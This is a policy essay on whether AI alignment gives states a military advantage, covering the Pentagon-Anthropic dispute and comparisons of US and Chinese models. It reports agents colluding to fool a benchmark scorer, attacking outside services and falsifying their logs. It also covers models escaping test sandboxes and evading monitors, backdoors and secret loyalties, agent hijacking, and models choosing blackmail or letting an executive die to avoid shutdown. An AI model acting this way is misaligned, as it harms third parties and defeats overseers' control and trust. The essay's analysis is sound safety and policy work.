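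OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, where each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of this traffic was about fooling the program that scored them. About 700 agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring program worked. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

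This was reward hacking on a scale nobody had planned for, and it matters for delegation because the agents' failures were highly correlated. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the group information. Agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A military could not rely on logs to supervise its agents if the agents could alter those logs.

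The case supports only limited conclusions. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, given some of them impossible tasks, and included an unreleased model known for its persistence. METR relied for much of the reading on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, and its data was missing a small part of the activity. An agent that drafts reports in a ministry is also in a very different position. But the test was fairly realistic for cyber operations, which are among the jobs a military would most like to delegate.

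Other developers had similar failures. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) mention an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems in May, and a case in which Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several firms. Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that AI labs could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside test environments. None of the leading American developers seems to have a level of assurance that the others lack, and nobody has yet secured much of any strategic advantage that trust might confer.

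AISI also had an incident, which occurred when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on, since a real attacker would have it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. The safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off, so the rate is weak evidence of how those models behave.

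AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. On 1 October, about eight weeks after it made the incident public, the institute announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. This is a small, clear example of the trust bottleneck, in which a state body withdrew access from a capable model until it had better controls. AISI put those controls around the model, so it did not have to wait for anyone to solve alignment. If security engineers can ease the bottleneck in about eight weeks, it will not hold a rival back for long, though giving an agent command of real forces would presumably take much more.

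Anthropic made a similar decision about its own tests and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had, among other things, used a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). The company described the real-world effects of the cases it had found as minimal.

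Anthropic can inspect its models more closely than any customer can, and it decided that testing them with a live internet connection was not worth the risk. Tests without the internet, however, provide less evidence of how a model behaves with it. A defence ministry would face the same difficulty, because the safest way to test a weapon-guiding agent is to keep it away from weapons, but that test provides the least evidence about whether to trust it with them.

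### Monitoring is getting harder

Until alignment is more dependable, the main alternative is to watch what a model does and stop it before it does harm. Many developers use a second AI model to read the first model's actions and the reasoning it writes out before acting. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked for AISI how well this could work on frontier models. They concluded that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

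UK AISI's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When testers told recent models to escape from weak sandboxes, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The models were following instructions in these tests, so the results measure what they can do, not how often they would do it unprompted.

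At least on these measures, then, capability is rising while assurance is falling. That supports the CNAS forecast that trust will become the tighter limit. A state could also lose assurance it already has. A ministry that approved an agent in 2025 because it could read the agent's reasoning may find the next version more useful but harder to check.

Withers and colleagues warn that a model punished for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out while still acting on them. If a government refused to buy any model whose reasoning showed signs of misconduct, it would give developers a reason to hide those signs. CNAS suggests that agencies test their own defences instead. A team would act as a misaligned model, with the real model's access to email or code, and see whether it could do harm before anyone noticed. Such a test can justify delegation without proving that the model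 is aligned, because it helps the agency limit the harm a misaligned model could do.

### Handing over AI research

A state could gain the most power by delegating AI research to AI. If AI can speed up the development of better AI, a country that trusts it with that work could get ahead and then use the improved models to extend its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. He gives this as a reason for the industry to slow down, not to promote Anthropic's products, though Anthropic is among the companies where he sees this starting to happen.

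The risk is also unusual because a flaw can pass from one model to the next. AI models now help write training data and code, shape the rewards that train new models, and evaluate the results. CNAS compares a model in this role to a trusted insider. A misaligned model could produce data that strengthens its tendencies, plant hidden behaviour in its successor, or overlook warning signs when evaluating it.

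If each new generation has a 90% chance of inheriting a flaw from the one before, the flaw will affect ten generations on average, counting the first. If it does the same harm in each, L is ten times as large as for a single model, and the threshold in the earlier example falls from 1% to 0.1%. Later models will also be more capable and have wider access, so each failure would probably do more harm than the last. But if researchers catch the flaw half the time at each generation, it affects only about two on average. Good checks between generations are therefore very valuable, perhaps more so than a better-aligned model at the start.

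AI companies already use AI to build AI without waiting for the threshold. They know about the failures of 2026, but none of them wants to be the one that stopped. This weakens the idea that developers will delegate work to AI only once they trust it. It also makes alignment more valuable to whoever has it, since a laboratory that delegates its research anyway will do better if its models don't sabotage their successors. CNAS recommends that agencies buy from at least two independent developers, partly so that one company's model can check another's. That would help against flaws specific to one company, but less against flaws that come from training methods the whole industry shares.

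### Sabotage

The delegation rule treats failure as an accident whose probability tests can estimate. But an enemy can cause failure deliberately by planting a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger is present. A saboteur would choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try, and save it for when it would do the most damage. Hundreds of thousands of clean trials would then be no evidence of safety, and every copy of the model could fail on the same day.

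In January 2024 Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, a study in which researchers planted backdoors in models. The models behaved normally without the trigger and passed standard safety tests. The backdoors also survived safety training, including adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The study showed that the usual way of correcting a model's behaviour can leave a hidden behaviour in place. The models are old now, and the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the study is not evidence that any state has done it.

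An Anthropic study from 2025 found that 250 documents in a model's training data could be enough to plant a backdoor. Lohn (2026), who works on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, cited the finding to a US congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*. The study's backdoor was harmless, only making the models produce gibberish when triggered, and the models were far smaller than frontier ones. Still, 250 documents is a minute share of what a developer collects, and nobody can read all of it.

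Alignment tools give some protection against sabotage. Withers and colleagues note that many methods for detecting and containing misalignment also work on sabotage, because a compromised model and a misaligned one may behave in much the same way. A monitor can block an unauthorised command without identifying who caused it. Interpretability might reveal a backdoor without anyone guessing the trigger, though nobody can rely on that yet. *Sleeper Agents* gives most reason to doubt post-training, the tool that does most to align commercial models.

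Much of the remaining protection is ordinary security, such as controlling who can alter a model and what goes into its training. CNAS proposes cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove facts about its training data without revealing the data. If a state were excellent at alignment but careless about security, its advantage would be fragile. It would also have more to lose than a state that used AI only for a few minor tasks, because delegating more to AI gives a saboteur something worth attacking. Resistance to jailbreaks is separate from protection against tampering, and a model can be strong in one and weak in the other.

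### States that delegate anyway

The trust argument assumes that governments hold back when they lack assurance. Hegseth's January memo, which put the danger of slowness above that of imperfect alignment, suggests that some won't. The position is not necessarily irrational. If a state that holds back will lose W to a faster rival, delegation pays when

*G + W > p × L*

With a G of 10, a W of 20 and an L of 1,000, the threshold is 3%, so the system with a 2% chance of failure is now worth using. The calculation is only as reliable as the estimate of W, which a government in a hurry can easily exaggerate. The officials who delegate can also easily underestimate L, since they may not bear the loss themselves.

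A state that delegates recklessly could also look successful for some time. If each delegation has a 2% chance of serious failure, the chance of having had no serious failure is 82% after ten delegations and 36% after fifty. A short war could end before the losses occur. This changes what the advantage in the CNAS argument consists of, though I would not call it a refutation.

Better alignment would lead a cautious state to delegate more to AI than its rival does. A bold state with the same advantage would delegate as much as its rival but suffer fewer disasters.

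The most prominent recent case is the American use of Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help find and select targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite American officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence of a fault in its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

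If the reports are right, better alignment might not have saved the school. Even a perfectly aligned system will recommend the wrong building if its map is out of date. Over-reliance is more relevant here, because it means that people trusted the system more than their evidence justified. At a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, a person who must approve each strike has little time to question it, even with a large staff sharing the work. The decision can then pass to the AI in practice while the rules still require human approval.

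The case is evidence against the idea that lack of trust will keep AI out of war. It is also some evidence that speed alone is a poor measure of advantage, since a strike on a school is a military and political loss as well as a moral catastrophe. The size of that loss is hard to judge while the cause of the strike is in dispute.

### Chinese views on trusting AI

Whether any of this favours one side depends partly on how willing China's armed forces are to rely on AI. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on the subject. The Chinese defence experts who wrote them saw serious technical obstacles to using AI in war the way their leaders hoped. Some of their doubts were about trust, including whether commanders could depend on systems whose decisions nobody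 could explain. Withers and colleagues have much the same worries about American systems.

The articles predate today's models, and experts writing in open journals may stress problems to attract funding for solving them. Despite their doubts, the People's Liberation Army is adopting AI. CNAS notes that it has been looking to build Chinese language models into its command and intelligence systems as the models have improved.

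Lohn argues that the Chinese Communist Party's need to control information also makes it acutely aware that foreign developers can build their worldview, or perhaps a hidden trigger, into a model. This gives the party a reason to prefer Chinese models even when American ones are better, but it does not show that Chinese commanders can trust the Chinese ones. The party worries about its officers' loyalty, so it may want a good deal of evidence before it gives their authority to a machine.

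## Whose instructions an aligned system follows

A general could be unable to use a trustworthy AI system because it reliably follows someone else's instructions. Suppose an official asks a model to list the Americans who attended a protest, using location records the government bought. Four models, each perfectly aligned with a different authority, would treat the request differently.

| Aligned with | Response to the official | What the state gets |
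|---|---|---|
| Its developer | Applies the developer's rules, which may forbid the job even where the law allows it | A tool it can direct only as far as the company agrees |
| Its user | Makes the list, as it would for anyone else at the keyboard | Full use of its own copies, though a thief gets the same from a stolen one |
| The law | Makes the list if it judges the job legal | Control within legal limits, as the model interprets them |
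| The government | Makes the list if the official's superiors have approved it | An asset it can direct, lawfully or not |

A state can direct an AI system as it likes, and be sure that a rival could not simply turn the system against it, only if the system is aligned with the government. The models that the United States buys are mostly aligned with their developers, who also let users and the law influence what the models do.

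### How developers rank authorities

Developers write long documents to settle what a model should do when instructions conflict. Anthropic's is called Claude's constitution. According to a Lawfare podcast with its primary author, Amanda Askell, it is more than 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it both to train Claude and to tell the public how Claude should behave. Nolan's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (2026) describes the January 2026 version as an attempt to teach the model how to think, not just what to do.

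Under the constitution, Claude generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses that build products on Claude), then to users, but the order is not strict. For example, an operator can limit Claude to questions about cooking but cannot turn it against users' basic interests. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a similar chain of command, from OpenAI's own rules through the developers who build on its models to the users.

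Neither document gives governments a rank of their own, so a defence ministry would be treated as a customer. Its headquarters could act as the operator and set rules that a soldier using the system could not override, much as in an ordinary chain of command. The developer's instructions would still take priority over those of headquarters.

Anthropic also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This aligns Claude more with the law, or with a view of what makes power legitimate, than with any person. But the constitution covers only Claude's general-release models. Anthropic trains some specialised models differently, and a government can negotiate over those.

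### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024 and Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security work, since March 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains how little control Anthropic kept over Claude Gov. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and a usage policy. In Claude Gov the safeguards only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and the usage policy is a contract that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

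That contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic had different reasons for objecting to fully autonomous weapons and to mass surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were not reliable enough to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but it had not accepted. Here the seller is applying the delegation rule and thinks the chance of failure is too high. The objection to mass surveillance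 would hold even if Claude never made a mistake. Amodei argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that existing law did not anticipate that AI could combine these records into a picture of anyone's life.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an account the government has not disputed, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but added that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

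Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He wrote that Anthropic's true objective was to seize veto power over military operations.

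### Why officials called Claude's values a supply-chain problem

The law that Hegseth first cited defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system or plant an unwanted function in it. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had negotiated for the Pentagon, argued in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also wrote that the company had demanded a role in approving operations. He later said that Anthropic had offered to let officials call in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a military would understandably not want to depend on a phone call to a company.

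The US District Court did not accept the claim that Anthropic could disable Claude. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use.

Michael made a better argument on television. The Decoder's *US military chief says Anthropic's AI models pollute the supply chain* quotes him as objecting that Anthropic built a "different policy preference" into Claude through its constitution, and that soldiers could end up with ineffective weapons and body armour as a result. This could happen without anyone at Anthropic interfering in an operation, because a model's training may lead it to refuse a task or do it badly. In a mild case in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused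 some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Testing would probably reveal refusals as common as these, but a rare refusal that appears only in war would be much harder to find.

However, Michael's argument applies to every developer, since all of them train preferences into their models. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its distrust of Anthropic. Even that distrust seems less firm in light of Michael's own emails. On 4 March, two days after he wrote the memo, he told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

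### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clause, which lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused. But OpenAI says its three red lines rule out using the models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

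The contract protects these red lines mainly by referring to existing rules. For example, OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes its own policy, so it might be able to relax this limit. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The clauses it has published only partly support this, because they give a date for the directive on testing autonomous weapons but not for the policy requiring human control.

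OpenAI got stronger wording on surveillance after the announcement. Language added on 2 March prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, the practice Amodei had singled out. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

OpenAI relies more on technical control. Its models run only in the cloud, so the Pentagon cannot install them on a drone. OpenAI operates and updates the safeguards itself, and its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers stay involved. By this account, OpenAI can watch for violations and block them, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov.

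The Pentagon therefore rejected two contractual limits from a company that had no way to enforce them, and accepted a supplier that kept direct access to the running system. If officials had mainly feared that a company might interrupt a military operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried them more. Hegseth's public statements suggest that he cared more about who had the formal right to decide. That is a reasonable concern for a defence secretary, but holding that right does not give the military a system that works without the supplier's cooperation.

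### Where the dispute stands

Two courts have reached opposite conclusions under different laws. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

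The majority's reasoning could apply to many AI companies besides Anthropic. At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that a model's unpredictability, combined with the government's distrust of the vendor, was enough to justify treating it as a risk (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Every frontier model is unpredictable to some degree, so by this reasoning a company's standing would depend largely on whether officials trust it.

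On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. For now, Anthropic remains excluded from military contracts, but the wider ban is not in effect.

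According to press reports that Lin cites in her order, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, started using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, about a month after the designation. At least one military agency seems to have wanted the model for its ability to find security flaws, regardless of its maker's politics.

### A private veto or a safeguard

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. AFPI's Joel Thayer argues that a company may decline the government's business but cannot become part of military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. On this reading, a company that makes its models follow company rules withholds power from the state, and it withholds more as its alignment techniques improve.

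Anthropic refused two uses of Claude and offered to continue with everything else, including operational planning and cyber operations. Amodei wrote that, to the company's knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. For those two uses, the Pentagon lost at most Claude's advantage over the best model another company would supply without the limits. It lost Claude for other tasks because the government banned the model. Most of the loss was therefore the government's choice, and officials may have thought that deterring other companies from setting conditions was worth losing a useful model.

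The veto would matter more if every leading developer refused the same thing. OpenAI describes its red lines as generally shared by several other labs. If so, Hegseth has fewer alternatives than he implied. A state facing such a refusal could compel a company to cooperate, build its own models, or settle for worse ones. The Pentagon might obtain a copy of Claude by compulsion, but it would be less likely to get willing help from the researchers who know how to retrain it.

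On the other reading, a company's limits can stop a state from misusing AI. Mass surveillance used to require a large staff, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. If a model can do this work, the developer's rules are one of the few remaining checks. Anthropic's limits were weak protection because the company could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude. OpenAI's would be stronger if its safeguards work as described.

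Nobody elected Amodei either, and a company that can stop a government from spying on protesters can also block policies that voters want. Legislation would be better than a contract or a constitution that a company wrote for its own model. The surveillance dispute arose partly because Congress had not closed the gap that Amodei described.

A ban on mass surveillance of Americans would do little to weaken the United States militarily against China, but a ban on autonomous weapons could put it at a major disadvantage if China fields such weapons and they work. If the weapons are as unreliable as Anthropic believes, the ban would keep the United States from making a serious mistake by deploying them.

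### Training a model to deceive only the enemy

Even if a company and a government agreed completely on what a model should do, training it to do so would be difficult. Civilian training steers models away from the secrecy, deception and force that military work needs, and CNAS points out that a military model must use these only when the right person has authorised it to.

A model that runs a deception operation might send false radio traffic to suggest that a brigade is in the north when it is in the south. The model has to lie to the enemy, tell its own commander the truth, and refuse to answer an officer who lacks the clearance. If it has learned only that deception is acceptable when it helps the mission, it may also hide bad news from a commander who would call the mission off, and an army would be better off without such a model.

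Some evidence suggests that bad habits spread in this way. CNAS cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to reward hack became more likely to deceive and commit sabotage in unrelated tasks. When the researchers presented reward hacking as acceptable during training, the models did not learn to treat it as a transgression, and the wider misbehaviour did not follow. Clearly authorising military deception might therefore help keep it from spreading to other tasks, though an experiment on reward hacking is weak evidence about deception in war.

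Specifications that rank authorities are a natural tool for this problem, and CNAS notes that leading developers have moved towards them. But they also require a way to confirm that an authorisation is genuine. If the model treats a line in its instructions as proof of rank, a spy or a mutinous officer can gain authority by typing the same line. The military would need to verify orders outside the model, with access controls and cryptographic signatures, as it does for other sensitive systems.

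A model could also err in the opposite direction. CNAS warns that a model might blow the whistle inappropriately, or quietly save passwords so it could act later. A model with strong ethical training might report a secret but lawful operation because it resembled a crime. Human soldiers have to make similar judgements, but they usually know more about their situation than a model that sees only a few documents.

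This work could give a state an advantage, because the civilian market is unlikely to supply it. A bank has no use for a model that lies convincingly to one group and never to another. A state that wanted such a model would need close cooperation from developers who understand both the model and its training. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic may make some developers more careful about offering that cooperation. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

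### Obedient AI and the autocrat's enforcers

Alignment techniques do not inherently favor any political system, although Rosenblatt and other supporters of the strategic claim usually hope that alignment will help democracies. The method that trains a model to refuse a request for a nerve agent can also train it to refuse a question about the Tiananmen massacre.

Autocrats may even have more to gain from obedient AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers, and that powerful AI could remove this dependence. Human enforcers sometimes refuse orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A ruler with machines that never refused would have less reason to fear such disobedience and less need to keep generals and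 police chiefs content.

The argument holds only if alignment is good enough to make the machines reliable. Otherwise, a ruler who replaces unreliable officers with them gains little, and the machines could all fail together. The Chinese Communist Party would also have to trust whoever trains and maintains them. Fewer people would be able to betray the Party, but each could do more damage.

Greater control at home could strengthen or weaken a government abroad. It could free money and troops to use against a rival and make the government more willing to fight an unpopular war. But it could also mean that nobody dares to tell the ruler the war is going badly.

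Beijing may also find it easier to direct its companies. Anthropic describes Chinese laboratories as under the party's jurisdiction and control, and argues that if one of them had built a model like Mythos first, the party would have had first access to it. Washington had to rely on Anthropic to brief officials voluntarily before giving outsiders access. Anthropic did so in April, even while it and the government were fighting in court.

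### Coups in democracies

Obedient AI could also help someone overthrow a democracy. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe three ways in which a small group could use AI to seize power:

- A head of state or another leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, which it would pass on to later models that it helped to build.
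- A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade or hack their way to power.

Personal loyalty is the hardest of these to reconcile with the strategic claim, because the system does exactly what the leader intends and nothing has failed technically. A president with a fully obedient robot army has a stronger military than one whose army might refuse an unlawful order, but the country is less protected from the president. A secret loyalty is a kind of backdoor, so methods for finding backdoors would help against it.

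Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers add rules against helping with coups to their models' specifications, check models for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to powerful systems so that no single group monopolises them. Anthropic's instruction that its models refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately is a rule of this kind. The same analysis also gives reason to be wary of companies, since the people best placed to plant a secret loyalty work for the developer.

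A democracy therefore has reason to want military AI that follows lawful orders and refuses unlawful ones, and to let courts and legislators check how developers trained it. Such a system would obey the government a little less than a dictator's AI obeys the dictator. In a war against another state, this may make almost no difference, because most useful orders are lawful. The greater problem is that a model that must judge legality for itself could delay a lawful strike when the law is ambiguous, which is close to the failure that the Washington judges feared.

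### Whether censorship makes models worse

The most hopeful argument for democracies is that political control makes a model less useful. Chinese regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values" (Drexel, 2026, *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*), so developers must train their models to avoid or distort some subjects. An official who asked such a model how people in Taiwan would react to a blockade might get the party's view of what people there should think.

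The best-known evidence of damage to non-political tasks comes from CrowdStrike, an American security company. In November 2025 it published tests in which it asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, for code and varied the description of who the code was for. R1 wrote code with security vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the prompt had no politically sensitive details, and 27% of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 also refused about 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing bans, though it sometimes planned a full answer in its reasoning first.

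CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to follow the party line might have taught it to associate certain words with something bad, which then affected its work on unrelated tasks. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had sabotaged the code on purpose. CrowdStrike's explanation is plausible, given that reward hacking can spread into other misbehaviour, but the company could not inspect R1's training. The model it tested also dates from January 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the Chinese models of late 2026.

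The effect also occurs outside censorship. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell to about chance when the prompt described a user who meant harm. Both cases suggest that training a model to treat a subject as dangerous can lower the quality of its answers without any warning. American developers train models this way for weapons and crime, and Chinese developers have to do so for politics as well.

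The harm to the Chinese state from a fault like R1's depends on which parts of the state it affects. An army unit seeking logistics help in Guangdong may never mention a sensitive subject, but police and soldiers stationed in Tibet mention one whenever they give their location. The fault could therefore affect the systems they use to keep control there.

Beijing could avoid much of this by giving officials a less restricted model, as Anthropic did for American agencies with Claude Gov. The party would then have to decide whom to trust with it. In *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a podcast from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, Chhabra called the party's need for control "insatiable". Such a government may accept a somewhat worse model if it will not tell officers things they are not supposed to know.

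## How far American and Chinese models differ, and whether buyers care

Good alignment gives the United States an edge over China only if Chinese models are worse aligned. American government testers have found large differences between the two countries' models, but most of their tests measure whether a model refuses to help criminals. A general would care more about whether the model does what she asks and reports the results honestly.

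### Refusing criminals and resisting hijackers

The best-known comparison is a September 2025 evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models. It covered three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

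CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a website. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow the hidden instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' login details.

Hijacking matters more than jailbreaks for the strategic claim because a hijacker takes control of the agent from its user, whereas a jailbreak usually hurts someone other than the user. An army, for example, would lose control of its logistics agent if the agent followed an instruction in an enemy's email.

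According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI tested downloaded copies of the models, so the results leave out any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service. The government also had a message to promote, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates".

CAISI later reported more favorable results for a Chinese developer in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company released in June 2026. The testers chose the most effective of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks for each situation, and none succeeded against the model. When they used an automated system to keep improving an attack, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as closed American ones.

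GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most of 30 cyber requests with a plainly malicious purpose, even when the testers added a jailbreak. But when they asked it to build working exploits without stating a bad purpose, it refused none of ten tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with extra filters, and GLM-5.2 as a buyer would download it, without any. The comparison reflects what a buyer would get, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from training.

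GLM-5.2 did best on the risks that most affect its customers, such as someone hijacking an agent that reads a company's email. Other misuse harms people who didn't choose the model. In September and October 2026, for example, an attacker reportedly breached several large South Korean banks with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, and the banks could not have prevented this by choosing a safer model. GLM-5.2's results fit what we would expect if Chinese developers work on safety mainly to please customers, though one model is weak evidence.

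Weak refusals may not put the Chinese state at any disadvantage. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. That is bad for potential victims but convenient for China's cyber forces. American agencies, by contrast, have had to negotiate for models that refuse less.

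Removing an open-weight model's refusals is also cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost for Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Chinese developers could therefore match American refusal rates without making their published models much harder to misuse.

### Whether the models serve their operators

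The strategic claim needs different evidence, on whether models pursue their operators' goals without deception or reward hacking. Little such evidence covers both countries' models, and most of what does comes from fictional scenarios.

In April 2026 outside researchers published a safety evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to a summary in Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the model was about as capable as GPT and Claude models, but it refused fewer requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and had higher misalignment scores.

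*From 8B to Frontier*, a small grant-funded study, covered more models. It put 22 models from nine developers in charge of a fictional company's email and gave them reasons to misbehave, such as an executive's plan to shut them down. Depending on the scenario, a model could blackmail the executive, leak secrets, or cancel an emergency call and let him die. The study ran each condition 100 times.

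The Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 chose blackmail in 94% of runs, leaked secrets in 98% and let an executive die in 100%. The American models Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did each of these in at most 1% of runs. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, also American, had rates of 95%, 97% and 86%. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, also Chinese, often chose blackmail but let the executive die in only 4% of runs. So the differences between developers within each country were about as large as any difference between the countries.

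Part of the gap may be a time lag. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose blackmail in 91% of runs, and Anthropic had earlier reported 96% for Claude Opus 4. Both models date from 2025, and about a year later both companies had almost eliminated the behaviour in their models. DeepSeek's blackmail rate, however, rose from 72% to 99% over four models.

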